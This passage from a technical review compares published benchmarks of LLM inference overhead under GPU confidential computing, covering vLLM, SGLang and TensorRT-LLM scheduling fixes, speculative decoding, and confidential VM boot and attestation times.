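A short calculation shows how much of the wait is queueing. Request number *k* arrives after *k*/10 seconds, but the server only gets to it after about *k*/1.54 seconds. Over *N* requests, the average wait is:

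average wait = (*N* ÷ 2) × (1 ÷ capacity − 1 ÷ arrival rate)

The paper does not give *N*. A value of 1,000 comes close to all four measured waits:

| Model and arrival rate | Protection | Capacity (requests/s) | Calculated wait | Measured wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 10 per second | Off | 1.54 | 275 s | 280 s |
| Mistral 7B, 10 per second | On | 1.32 | 329 s | 341 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 per second | Off | 1.01 | 395 s | 395 s |
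| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 per second | On | 0.84 | 495 s | 504 s |

Queueing thus explains nearly the whole wait. Waits were longer with protection on because the server had less capacity, and a longer test would have lengthened them in both modes. For comparison, when Zhu and colleagues sent an H100 one request at a time, protection raised the time to first token for an 8-billion-parameter model from 24 to 29 milliseconds, a 19% increase that no user would notice.

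The throughput figures from the overloaded server are still useful, because a full queue keeps the GPU supplied with work. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% for Mistral and 21.1% for Qwen, but they divide by the confidential throughput. As a share of the non-confidential throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. The reported gaps show how much more capacity an operator would need to get back to the original output.

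In the experiment with a fixed number of requests, Qwen with 32 in progress completed 0.97 per second without protection and 0.84 with it, a loss of 13%. The median time to first token, however, rose from 2.9 to 20.8 seconds, because the confidential server had reached its capacity and requests were queuing, while the ordinary server still had some room. With 40 or 50 requests, both servers were full and the difference shrank to 9.7%. An operator who sizes a confidential service from tests on an ordinary one could therefore see a similar jump in latency even if throughput falls only modestly.

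### Results on Blackwell

Yin and Wang tested the widest range of workloads on a B300, using vLLM. In their main throughput tests, losses ranged from 1.1% to 27.6%. The smallest loss was for GPT-OSS-120B with requests arriving at 1.19 per second. A server under such a light load has spare capacity, so protection hardly changed the number of tokens it delivered. This result shows that a protected server can still handle light traffic, but not how much capacity it has lost.

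Busy servers lost more performance. Two dense models, which use all their weights for every token, lost 13.0% and 14.2%. Two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, lost 24.6% and 27.6%. Outside the main set, DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 36–41% and GLM-4.7-Flash lost 23–59%.

Even for one model on one GPU type, the result depends on how the test is run. For Qwen3.6-27B on a B300, Yin and Wang report a loss of 13.0% in the main set, 21.5% in a comparison of scheduling settings and 26.5% in a profiling test. They explain that the profiling test covered only a warm, steadily running server, whereas the 13.0% is an average over a whole run, including startup effects. The higher figures are probably more accurate for a service that runs all day.

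Verma and Drean ran Gemma 4 31B on one B300 with vLLM 0.22.0 and eight requests at once. With prompts and answers of 128 tokens each, throughput fell from 569 to 444 tokens per second, a loss of 22.0%. With prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 512, it fell from 272 to 242, a loss of 11.0%.

Asad and Grunseid report the largest difference between models within a single study. On a B200 with the same version of SGLang, Qwen3-8B lost 34–39% of its performance, while Nemotron-3-Super-120B lost 1.7–2.8%.

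### The single-GPU results together

The table gives throughput loss, converted where necessary. "Full" means as many requests as the server could handle.

| GPU | Model | Software | Requests at once | Loss | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM 0.5.4 | 1 / full | 6.8% / 3.2% | Zhu and colleagues |
| H100 | Phi-3 14B | vLLM 0.5.4 | 1 / full | 4.6% / 2.3% | Zhu and colleagues |
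| H100 | Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | vLLM 0.5.4 | 1 / full | about 0% | Zhu and colleagues |
| H100 | Llama 2 7B | vLLM 0.8.5 | Various | 4.4–7.5% | *Confidential LLM Inference* |
| H100 | Qwen2.5 14B and 32B | vLLM | Full | about 1.5% | *Here is a GIFT* |
| H100 | Mistral 7B | Not named | 100 | 14.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not named | 50 | 16.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM 0.5.4 | 1 / full | 8.8% / 7.5% | Zhu and colleagues |
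| H200 | Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | vLLM 0.5.4 | 1 / full | 2.3% / 0.6% | Zhu and colleagues |
| H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit | TensorRT-LLM 0.17 | 1 / 64 | about 39% / 26% | Schambach and colleagues |
| H200 | Llama 3.1 8B / Llama 3.3 70B | Not given | Not given | 8% / 1% | Verma and Drean |
| H200 | Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM 0.22.1 | Many | 11.2% | Yin and Wang |
| B200 | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | SGLang 0.5.13 | 16 / 64 | 2.8% / 1.7% | Asad and Grunseid |
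| B200 | Qwen3-8B | SGLang 0.5.13 | 16 / 64 | 34.4% / 38.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Qwen3.5-9B | vLLM 0.22 | 8 | 33.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | GPT-OSS-120B | vLLM | 1.19 arrivals per second | 1.1% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM | Mostly 128 | 13.0–26.5% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Gemma 4 31B | vLLM | 128 | 14.2% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Gemma 4 31B, short / long texts | vLLM 0.22.0 | 8 | 22.0% / 11.0% | Verma and Drean |
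| B300 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | vLLM | Many | 24.6% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | vLLM | Many | 27.6% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | vLLM | Various | 36–41% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | GLM-4.7-Flash, speculative decoding | vLLM | Various | 23–59% | Yin and Wang |

### Added milliseconds and normal step time

Converting the percentages back to milliseconds per decode step explains much of this spread. The times below are either published times per output token or the number of requests divided by throughput. The Gemma times are calculated the second way, so they include part of the prefill time.

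| Test | Normal step | Confidential step | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, H100, 1 request | 7.6 ms | 8.1 ms | 0.6 ms |
| Nemotron, B200, 16 requests | 12.4 ms | 12.7 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Nemotron, B200, 64 requests | 21.8 ms | 22.2 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Qwen3-8B, B200, 64 requests | 5.5 ms | 8.3 ms | 2.8 ms |
| Gemma 4 31B, B300, short texts | 14.1 ms | 18.0 ms | 4.0 ms |
| Gemma 4 31B, B300, long texts | 29.4 ms | 33.0 ms | 3.6 ms |
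| Qwen3.6-27B, B300, 128 requests | 21.5 ms | 30.2 ms | 8.7 ms |

Protection added nearly the same time per token in both Gemma tests, but the long prompts kept the GPU busy with prefill, so the added time was a smaller share of the total. Length matters much less when it hardly changes how long a step takes without protection. Zhu and colleagues compared requests of under 100 tokens with requests of 501 to 1,500 tokens. On the H100, the loss for the 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 7.2% to 6.7%. On the H200, the loss for the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 5.7% to 6.4%. The loss can also be large with long prompts, as it was for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 36–41% with prompts of about 8,000 tokens.

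Higher concurrency usually reduces the loss in the same way, as the Nemotron rows show. Schambach and colleagues saw the loss fall by a third as concurrency rose from one request to 64. On Yin and Wang's B300, the loss for Qwen3.6-27B fell from 22.0% with 128 requests to 16.5% with 512.

Qwen3-8B on SGLang is the exception. Its loss grew from 34.4% to 38.9% as requests rose from 16 to 64, probably because more requests give the CPU more work between steps, such as checking which requests have finished. Without overlap, the GPU has to wait for this work.

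### Model size

Larger models generally lose less performance because their steps take longer. Zhu and colleagues saw this on both GPUs. On an H200, Verma and Drean measured a loss of 8% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

The Mozilla results seem to contradict this, since Wang and colleagues found a larger loss for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model than for Mistral 7B. They suggest that larger models may need more spare capacity. But Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Mistral. In the fixed-rate test without protection, each user received a token every 20 milliseconds from Qwen and every 35 milliseconds from Mistral, so a given delay is a larger share of Qwen's time per token.

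This probably accounts for much of the loss in other mixture-of-experts models too. Yin and Wang instead attribute the loss to routing tokens to experts, which causes more small crossings between CPU and GPU. In their results, protection added 70 milliseconds per 1,000 tokens to the dense Gemma model and 68 to the mixture-of-experts one. The second lost twice the share of its speed because it was more than twice as fast without protection. For the Qwen models, however, the added time rose from 45 milliseconds in the dense model to 62 in the mixture-of-experts one, so extra crossings may matter there. This comparison is rough because it assumes similar loads, and Yin and Wang state the load only for the dense Gemma model.

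The number of parameters a model uses per token is a better guide for planning than its total size. The precision of the weights also matters. Schambach and colleagues compressed their model's weights to 8 bits, which halves the data the GPU must read compared with 16 bits. The H200 can read 8 GB of weights in about 1.7 milliseconds, so a delay of one millisecond is a large fraction of the step. Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on an H200 with older software at 7.5 milliseconds per token, and their loss was much smaller.

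### Software version and overlap

Protection added 2.8 milliseconds to Qwen3-8B but only 0.4 to Nemotron on the same kind of GPU, a difference that model size cannot explain. Asad and Grunseid trace it to asynchronous scheduling. SGLang normally schedules this way, but it turns the feature off for Mamba hybrids such as Nemotron because each step needs the running state from the previous one. Nemotron was therefore already running without the scheduling benefit that Qwen3-8B lost under protection.

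Qwen3-8B lost the overlap between CPU and GPU work when protection was on. With 64 requests in progress, the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%, and power use fell from 687 to 543 watts, because the GPU was waiting for the CPU. If protection had added only 0.4 milliseconds, as it did for Nemotron, Qwen3-8B would have lost about 7% instead of 39%, so most of its loss seems to come from the lost overlap.

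The early Hopper tests could not show this effect in vLLM because they used older versions. Zhu and colleagues used 0.5.4, and the ETH researchers used 0.8.5. Asynchronous scheduling was still experimental and optional in version 0.10.0, according to a reply in the vLLM forum thread *Performance degradation report (0.9.0.1 vs 0.10.0)*. It was the default by the time of the B300 tests in 2026.

Better software increased the relative overhead of confidential mode by speeding up the baseline. On an H200, Yin and Wang found that asynchronous scheduling raised throughput by 10% with confidential mode off but had no effect with it on. This difference accounts for most of the 11.2% loss they measured. The older figures of 4–8% were probably right for their time, but they come from servers that lacked this now common optimization.

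CUDA graphs are a second software setting with a large effect. When Verma and Drean turned them off in vLLM, the decode overhead rose by another 25–35 percentage points. Benchmark results can also become outdated quickly. TensorRT-LLM 0.17 had some of the largest losses on Hopper, but NVIDIA has since adapted the program to confidential mode, and Verma and Drean found overheads as low as about 1% with a later version.

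### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up answers by having a small, fast model, or an extra part of the main model, guess several tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass. If the guesses are good, the server needs fewer passes through the main model. But guessing and checking require extra exchanges between CPU and GPU, which are slow in confidential mode.

In Verma and Drean's tests, speculative decoding raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. They don't make clear whether 70% means lost throughput or added delay. If it is added delay, the throughput loss is about 41%. That reading fits better with Yin and Wang's results for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the loss ranged from 23% to 59% and was worst with a single request and heavy use of speculation. On the H100, the figures in *Here is a GIFT* imply a loss of about 9%, up from 1.5–4.4% without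 speculation.

Speculation can make a confidential server faster even when it raises the percentage loss. For example, a server might produce 100 tokens per second normally and 78 in confidential mode. If speculation doubles the normal speed to 200 and the loss rises to 41%, the confidential server produces 118 tokens per second. At these loss rates, speculation helps if it makes the unprotected server at least 1.32 times as fast. An operator should compare speeds with and without speculation in confidential mode, because the speedup there will be smaller than the one reported for ordinary servers.

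### Why faster GPUs lose a larger share

Yin and Wang report that one vLLM workload lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. They attribute the larger loss to the B300's shorter steps.

The timings are consistent with this. On the B300, confidential mode added 8.7 milliseconds to a normal step of 21.5. If it added the same amount on the RTX PRO 6000, a 10% loss would mean a normal step of about 78 milliseconds and a confidential step of 87. A confidential step on the B300 takes 30 milliseconds, so the ratio would be 2.9. This is realistic, because Yin and Wang found the B300 to be 1.55–3.80 times as fast in confidential mode across matched tests.

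The CPU can also limit performance without confidential mode. vLLM's *GPT-OSS Performance Optimizations on NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that the GPU is now so fast that the CPU often can't issue work quickly enough to keep it busy. The developers added asynchronous scheduling to address this, but confidential mode removes this remedy.

The B300's greater speed probably explains only part of the increase in lost throughput for Qwen3.6-27B, from 11.2% on the H200 to 21.5% on the B300, because the delay itself also grew. Yin and Wang's throughput figures imply that protection added 36 milliseconds per 1,000 tokens on the H200 and about 60 on the B300 in the scheduling comparison. If the delay had stayed at 36 milliseconds, the B300 would have lost about 14%. Slower kernel launches on Blackwell could be one reason for the longer delay. Another, which Yin and Wang suggest, is that trying to overlap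 copies on the B300 adds time even though the copies still run one after another.

The comparison with the RTX PRO 6000 has a similar weakness, because the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM and so the software changed along with the GPU. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with one request at a time, the H100 and H200 were equally fast without protection, at about 132 tokens per second for the smallest model, but the H200 lost more speed with protection on. The two machines had different amounts of CPU memory and may have differed in other ways, so the host probably matters too.

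### How reliable the figures are

Most of the Blackwell numbers come from single runs. Yin and Wang had the B300 for a limited time and have returned it. They advise readers to rely only on large effects, and 13% is the smallest loss they interpret. Verma and Drean also generally ran each test once per mode. Wang and colleagues averaged three trials in the experiment with a fixed number of requests. Differences of one or two percentage points between studies are too small to interpret.

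Sellers have a commercial interest in reporting small losses, and their advertising reflects it. Phala's product documentation advertises up to 99% efficiency for protected H100 and H200 GPUs, and NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance. With unmodified software, only a few of the tests in the table come that close, mainly those with slow models, light loads or no overlap to lose. But sellers have also published some of the worst results. Phala, Confidential.ai and Tinfoil all report losses above 20% on Blackwell. Each has a reason to publish them, because it has worked on software changes that reduce the loss, and a large initial loss makes those changes look more valuable. The ETH and Mozilla teams don't have that reason, and they still report losses of 4.4% to 17.5% on the H100.

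The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody has yet published figures showing whether confidential mode makes very slow requests more common. These studies report averages and medians, and Wang and colleagues point out that their data lack the 90th and 99th percentiles. A service can have a good median while one request in a hundred takes many times longer. Slow requests matter most for agents that make many model calls in a row. If 1% of calls are very slow, a task with 50 calls has about a 40% chance of including at least one.

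## Experiments that change the serving software

Measuring a server's speed with protection on and off shows how much is lost but not why. To find the cause, a tester can change one part of the serving software and check whether the lost speed returns. Yin and Wang did this most thoroughly, using vLLM. Asad and Grunseid, Verma and Drean, and NVIDIA tested modified versions of SGLang or TensorRT-LLM. All four groups have a commercial interest in showing that software can fix the loss.

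### How overlap can slow a server down

On an ordinary server, asynchronous scheduling works like this:

1. The GPU starts a decode step for all the current requests.
2. Meanwhile, the CPU prepares the next step. It decides which requests continue, builds small tables of indices that the GPU will need, and starts copying them to the GPU. Each call that starts a copy returns at once.
3. The GPU finishes its step and begins the next one immediately, because everything it needs has arrived.
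4. The new tokens travel back to the CPU in the background.

In confidential mode, the second stage is delayed because a call that starts a copy doesn't return until the copy has finished. Copies within one CUDA context also run one after another, so a table may have to wait while tokens are copied in the opposite direction. The CPU falls behind, and the GPU sits idle after finishing its step.

At that point the server has lost the benefit of overlap but still does the extra work that overlap requires, such as managing separate CUDA streams. It can therefore end up slower than a server that schedules synchronously, running a step, copying the new tokens back, and only then preparing the next step.

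### The four-way comparison

Yin and Wang ran Qwen3.6-27B under both kinds of scheduling, with protection on and off. The B300 runs had 128 requests in progress. The table shows tokens per second.

| Protection | Scheduling | B300 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Asynchronous (default) | 4,522 | 3,497 |
| Off | Synchronous | 4,153 | 3,174 |
| On | Asynchronous (default) | 3,550 | 3,106 |
| On | Synchronous | 4,104 | 3,133 |

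On the B300, asynchronous scheduling made the unprotected server 8.9% faster and the protected server 13.5% slower. Protection added 7.46 milliseconds per output token with asynchronous scheduling. Switching to synchronous scheduling cut that added delay to 0.36 milliseconds, a reduction of about 95%, with encryption still on.

An operator can make this change with one startup option, `--no-async-scheduling`, which recovers 57% of the lost throughput. Yin and Wang put the remaining overhead at about 1%, but they compare the confidential server with an ordinary server that also runs synchronously. Compared with the faster, asynchronous server that an operator would otherwise run, the loss is still 9.2%.

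The difference between the two baselines is larger for a mixture-of-experts model. Synchronous scheduling raised the protected throughput of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 3,981 to 4,296 tokens per second. Yin and Wang report a remaining overhead of about 5% compared with a synchronous server, but the throughput is 18.7% below the default unprotected server's 5,282 tokens per second.

On the H200, asynchronous scheduling neither helped nor hurt with protection on, so changing the option reduced the loss only from 11.2% to 10.4%.

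Even on the B300, the reversal depends on the load. In later runs with 128 requests, synchronous scheduling was 6% faster than asynchronous scheduling under protection, compared with 16% in the first set. With 512 requests the two were nearly equal, at 5,004 and 5,026 tokens per second. Asynchronous scheduling lost its benefit under protection on both GPUs and at both loads, so that finding is better supported than the reversal, which rests on single runs at one level of concurrency. Turning asynchronous scheduling off did not meaningfully slow a protected server in any of these tests.

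### The profile and the failed patches

Yin and Wang also profiled the same model on a B300 using PyTorch's profiler, which records how long each operation takes. Throughput was 26% lower in this steady run. The table shows the average time for each kind of copy.

| Kind of copy | Calls | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocate new memory, then copy to the GPU | 1,138 | 31.7 µs | 1,389 µs |
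| Copy into an existing buffer | 2,628 | 25.1 µs | 31.0 µs |
| Copy by the input-preparation helper | 260 | 18.2 µs | 18.4 µs |
| Copy for the attention layers | 192 | 27.0 µs | 27.8 µs |

The 1,138 allocate-and-copy calls took 44 times as long as normal and accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds of slowdown in the profile. vLLM makes six such calls in each decode step to send index tables to the GPU. At an extra 1.36 milliseconds per call, they add 8.1 milliseconds to each step, close to the 8.7 milliseconds that protection added. This is good evidence that the CPU delay occurs in these calls.

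A profile can't show why a call is slow, however, so Yin and Wang changed vLLM in several ways to test possible reasons:

| Change to vLLM | Suspected cause | Effect on time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Combine two of the small copies into one | Too many copies | −1.0 ms |
| Reuse one block of pinned memory | Allocating memory each time | +0.7 ms |
| Remove the extra CUDA stream and its waits | Managing the stream | −0.7 ms |
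| Reuse buffers and events on the default stream | Setting up each copy | −0.5 ms |
| Record the whole step as one CUDA graph | Graph split into pieces | Slightly worse |

None of these changes recovered much of the 8.7 milliseconds, and only synchronous scheduling made a large difference. If allocation had made the calls slow, the second patch should have helped, because it reused the memory.

Yin and Wang attribute the delay to a fixed setup time for each copy, but their four-way comparison suggests that this is not the main cause. A synchronous server presumably still has to send the GPU its tables, so if every copy needed more than a millisecond, most of the delay would have remained after the scheduling change. Instead, it fell to 0.36 milliseconds. The CPU more likely spends most of each slow call waiting for earlier work on the GPU or for another copy. Without that wait, a small confidential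 copy takes about 40 microseconds, and six would fit easily within the remaining delay. Waiting would also explain why Yin and Wang's estimate of 330 microseconds per copy is so much higher than the time they measured in isolation. This is an inference from the timings, and confirming it would require a trace of NVIDIA's driver.

### Moving the wait to another thread

Synchronous scheduling avoids the blocked copies but gives up overlap altogether. A better fix lets a copy block without stopping the scheduler.

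vLLM already separates starting a copy from waiting for it. vLLM's *gpu model runner* documentation describes a function that blocks until the copy to the CPU has finished, and the server can put off calling it until it needs the result. Confidential mode defeats this design because the server gets stuck earlier, when it starts the copy.

The fix is to run the copy in a worker thread. Python normally lets only one thread run at a time, but a thread that is waiting for CUDA lets others run. The main thread can therefore prepare and launch the next step while the worker waits for the copy to finish. The copy takes as long as before, but the GPU no longer has to wait for it.

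Yin and Wang's version changes about 30 lines of vLLM. These are their B300 results in tokens per second:

| Requests at once | Protected, asynchronous | Protected, synchronous | Protected, worker thread | Unprotected, asynchronous | Loss with worker thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,629 | 3,856 | 3,942 | 4,653 | 15.3% |
| 512 | 5,026 | 5,004 | 5,518 | 6,020 | 8.3% |

With 512 requests, the worker thread cut the speed loss from 16.5% to 8.3%, closing about 49% of the gap between the protected and unprotected servers. Yin and Wang state that the patch closes up to 92% of the gap, but that figure is the protected server's speed as a share of the unprotected server's speed. With 128 requests, the patch was only 2% faster than turning asynchronous scheduling off.

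The B300 results come from one series of runs that Yin and Wang could not repeat. They later adapted the patch for an H200, where it raised protected throughput by 6–7% with 64 to 512 requests. The H200 had lost 11.2% in the four-way comparison, so a gain of that size would leave a loss of 5–6%. The H200 result makes it much more likely that the method works, but it doesn't confirm the size of the B300 gain.

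### The same fix in SGLang

Asad and Grunseid report a much larger recovery in SGLang, from a loss of 34–39% to under 1%, but the unmodified server ran Qwen3-8B and the modified one ran Qwen2.5-72B with compressed weights. The larger model has longer decode steps, so it would probably have lost a smaller share of its speed even without the fix.

The larger model's losses also exceed 1% in some tests. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, answers of 256 tokens and up to 32 requests at once, the difference was between −0.2% and +0.6%, which is noise. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2%, and the worst was 6.5%, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024.

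A less prominent measurement is better evidence that the fix works. On a single GPU, the modified software reduced the time per output token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid don't name the model, but the numbers are close to those for Qwen3-8B with 64 requests, which took 8.28 milliseconds with protection and 5.48 without. If it was the same model, the fix removed nearly all of the delay, leaving a slowdown of about 3%.

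The worker thread may not account for all of the improvement, because Asad and Grunseid also stopped requesting pinned memory and changed the clock used by the autotuner. An autotuner tries several versions of a GPU function and keeps the fastest. With the unreliable CUDA timer, it can choose a slow version, which slows the GPU's own work. Asad and Grunseid write that they measured each change, but they publish only the combined result.

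NVIDIA made similar changes. It added a worker thread to SGLang and a reliable clock to the autotuner in FlashInfer, a library of GPU functions. It also extended CUDA graphs to prefill and to batches that mix prefill with decode. With the modified software, a large model on a B300 server lost between 1.0% and 7.5% of its throughput. NVIDIA did not publish a protected run without the changes, so we can't tell from its test how much each change contributed.

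### TensorRT-LLM

Verma and Drean compared three programs running Gemma 4 31B on one B300: ordinary vLLM, and versions of SGLang and TensorRT-LLM that NVIDIA had adapted to confidential mode. Across their tests, confidential mode increased the time between tokens by as little as 1% with the adapted software and by about 30% or more with vLLM. But the three programs differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence that the adaptations caused the difference than patching a single program would be.

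Verma and Drean attribute the better results to two changes. Both adapted programs copy tokens back on a worker thread, and TensorRT-LLM also replaces some pinned memory with ordinary memory. They cite modification 11573 for the memory change, but according to NVIDIA's *Releases* page, it adds an asynchronous worker to the sampler for MTP and EAGLE3, two speculative decoding methods. The citation therefore supports the worker-thread explanation better than the pinned-memory one. The same page lists a separate change to pinned memory, number 11762.

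Tinfoil has also started to adapt vLLM. Verma and Drean report that early patches reduced the overhead for Gemma by 40% in some experiments, but give no details of the patches or the tests.

### Kernel launches or blocked copies

Asad and Grunseid attribute the loss in SGLang to blocked copies, which they and Yin and Wang agree can destroy overlap. The two pairs disagree about vLLM. Asad and Grunseid attribute the 2.28 milliseconds added to each step of Qwen3.5-9B to about 185 kernel launches, while Yin and Wang attribute the loss in their own tests to small copies.

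There is strong evidence that launches aren't the main cause of the delay in Yin and Wang's workload. Synchronous scheduling removed nearly all of the delay, although it shouldn't reduce the number of launches. Recording the whole step as one CUDA graph does reduce that number, but it didn't help. Yin and Wang also write that turning graphs off slowed the protected and unprotected servers equally. This is weaker evidence because they give no timings, and because Verma and Drean found that protection added much more overhead with graphs off.

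The length of the decode step can explain why launches mattered so little. In the profiled run, an unprotected step took 21.5 milliseconds. If vLLM made about 185 launches per step, as Asad and Grunseid estimate for their model, each launch would give the GPU about 116 microseconds of work. A confidential launch on a B300 takes about 26 microseconds, so the CPU could issue launches faster than the GPU finished the work.

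Asad and Grunseid's model had only eight requests, and a normal step took 4.51 milliseconds, or about 24 microseconds of work for each of its 185 launches. They measured 15.7 microseconds for a launch on its own. At that rate, the launches would take 2.9 milliseconds, and the CPU could finish them while the GPU was busy. In their synthetic decode test, however, the protected step took about 35 microseconds per launch. At that rate, the launches would take 6.5 milliseconds, close to the 6.79 milliseconds they measured on the real server. Launches could therefore have caused the loss, but only if they took much longer than they did in isolation.

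Blocked copies could also have caused vLLM's loss. The test used vLLM 0.22, which normally schedules asynchronously, and Asad and Grunseid don't mention turning this off. They give both explanations, attributing the loss entirely to launches in one part of their paper and describing it in another as typical of a server without the worker thread.

Launches and blocked copies both cause delay, and their importance depends on the workload. The synthetic test shows that launches are the main cause when a program makes many of them and each starts little work. Yin and Wang's experiments show that blocked copies are the main cause for a larger model with many requests. For a small model on a fast GPU, either could be the main cause, or both could contribute. Repeating the Qwen3.5-9B test with synchronous scheduling could help separate them. If the 2.28-millisecond delay remained, launches would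 be the likely cause, and if most of it disappeared, blocked copies would be.

In practice, an operator should use CUDA graphs and also prevent copies from blocking the scheduler. Fixing one problem doesn't solve the other.

### Encrypting data ahead of time

PipeLLM, a research system that Tan and colleagues presented in 2025, addresses a different delay. Servers without enough GPU memory keep moving weights or KV cache between the CPU and the GPU, and in confidential mode the GPU has to wait while the CPU encrypts each block.

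PipeLLM predicts which blocks of data the GPU will need next and encrypts them while the GPU is still computing, so they are ready to send when needed. If it predicts the wrong block or order, it must rearrange the transfers or encrypt the data again, because the encryption depends on the message count. It requires no changes to the model server or the hardware. On an H100, Tan and colleagues report throughput losses below 19.6% for models with 13 to 175 billion parameters, compared with losses of up to 88% without PipeLLM.

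Later measurements suggest that preparing the encryption in advance could save a lot of time on the H100, where one CPU core could encrypt data only slightly faster than the link transferred it. The potential gain for a large copy seems smaller on Blackwell. Yin and Wang found that the shared copy channels limit the transfer rate when many contexts are in use, and PipeLLM's predictions don't add channels.

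PipeLLM has almost nothing to speed up during decode when the whole model is in GPU memory, because encryption takes so little time. The delay there comes from launches or from copies that block the scheduler, and encrypting a few hundred bytes early would not change either. Yin and Wang regard PipeLLM as complementary to their work. PipeLLM adds overlap to the encryption of large transfers, whereas they found that a server sometimes runs faster with its existing overlap removed.

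### Which fixes have reached released software

Most users install a released version of a serving program and keep its default settings, so the speed they get depends on which fixes the developers have adopted. As of December 2026, this differs between the three programs.

The fixes for vLLM are still separate patches. Phala has published its worker-thread patch and Tinfoil is developing its own changes, but neither reports that the vLLM project has accepted them. In the release notes for version 0.11.1, the vLLM project said it expected to turn on asynchronous scheduling by default in the next release, but this setting works badly in confidential mode. Yin and Wang recommend that serving programs detect confidential mode and change their defaults automatically. Until vLLM does so, operators have to set the scheduling option by hand.

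SGLang's status is less clear. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the worker thread was not yet standard in released serving programs, and that developers working on the same problem had seen losses of 40–87% on other models at high concurrency. NVIDIA built its test system from SGLang 0.5.12 and two pull requests (proposed code changes), number 28251 for SGLang and number 3638 for FlashInfer, so users who installed version 0.5.12 alone did not get NVIDIA's results.

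SGLang has since reached version 1.0. On December 3, 2026, its *environment variables* page listed no setting for confidential mode. The worker may still be included, because the program could detect the mode by itself or use a different kind of setting. An operator can check whether the installed version contains pull request 28251 and compare speeds with protection on and off.

Piecewise CUDA graphs, which record a step in several sections, are on by default in SGLang but still labeled experimental. *Fix Piecewise CUDA Graph crash with -enable-mixed-chunk* (jianyingzhu, 2026) describes a contributor's March 2026 fix for crashes that occurred when the server mixed prefill and decode in one batch. These graphs reduce the number of launches, but they don't stop a copy from blocking the scheduler.

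TensorRT-LLM is furthest along, since NVIDIA lists the worker for speculative decoding in its release notes. A contributor, mikeiovine (2026), merged the related change to pinned memory into the main code on February 27, 2026. Some installations may lack these changes. NVIDIA's *tensorrt-llm 1.2.1* (2026) page dates that version to April 20, and in about mid-August NVIDIA was still issuing test versions of 1.3.0. Verma and Drean got their good results with one of those test versions, so users of 1.2.1 may not get the same speed.

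An ordinary user therefore can't count on the 1–3% losses that sellers report for modified software. A vLLM user running a model like Qwen3.6-27B on a busy B300 server can expect to lose around 20% with default settings. In Yin and Wang's tests, turning off asynchronous scheduling reduced that loss to 9–17%. On an H200, the default loss is about 11%.

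## Startup, model loading and cache restoration

Serving benchmarks usually measure performance only once the model is in GPU memory and requests are flowing. They leave out work that an operator has to wait for when starting a new machine, switching models or resuming an old conversation. Much of that work is moving large amounts of data, which confidential computing slows far more than it slows arithmetic.

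A confidential server first boots its VM and starts the GPU in confidential mode. After a verifier accepts the evidence for both, a key broker releases the key to the weights. The VM then decrypts the weights and copies them to the GPU. The published timings cover separate steps on different machines, so adding them up gives only a rough total.

### Booting the confidential VM

In *Confidential VMs Explained* (2024), Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, mostly at the Technical University of Munich, timed the boot of VMs with eight virtual CPUs and no GPU. Intel supplied the TDX machine and approved the publication of its results. The table gives median times in seconds.

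| VM memory | Intel, ordinary | Intel TDX | AMD, ordinary | AMD SEV-SNP, Linux 6.8 | AMD SEV-SNP, Linux 6.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 2.8 | 10.7 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| 64 GB | 3.2 | 15.9 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 15.0 |
| 256 GB | 4.3 | 24.0 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 30.8 |

In the TDX and Linux 6.9 tests, boot time grew with the VM's memory size because the host separated all of the VM's memory from its own before launch. Linux 6.8 used a different scheme on AMD, and boot time hardly grew with memory size in that test.

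VMs that serve large models often have far more than 256 GB of memory. Between 128 and 256 GB, each extra gigabyte added about 41 milliseconds to boot time on Intel and 82 on AMD with the newer kernel. If those rates held above 256 GB, a VM with 1,024 GB would take roughly 56 seconds to boot on Intel and 94 on AMD, though later kernels may handle memory differently.

A confidential VM must also accept each piece of memory before first using it. In Misono and colleagues' test, a program that filled 32 GB of new memory took 29.1 seconds under TDX and 15.2 seconds in an ordinary VM. On the second run, the TDX time fell to 13.0 seconds, about the same as in an ordinary VM. A server that loads its weights into fresh memory right after booting may therefore take longer than one that has been running for a while.

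### Attestation at startup

Schambach and colleagues measured attestation of a TDX VM and an H200 together. It took an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs, measured from when the VM began collecting evidence until it received the result.

The check would probably take longer in a production service. The verifier ran on the same host and Intel's certificates were already in a local cache, so the result leaves out most network delay. The team also had to skip the function that verifies Intel's signature because the server was a pre-production system, and they skipped any GPU measurements that the verifier did not recognize. Even if the full check took several times as long, it would still be faster than booting a large VM.

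### Attestation for every session

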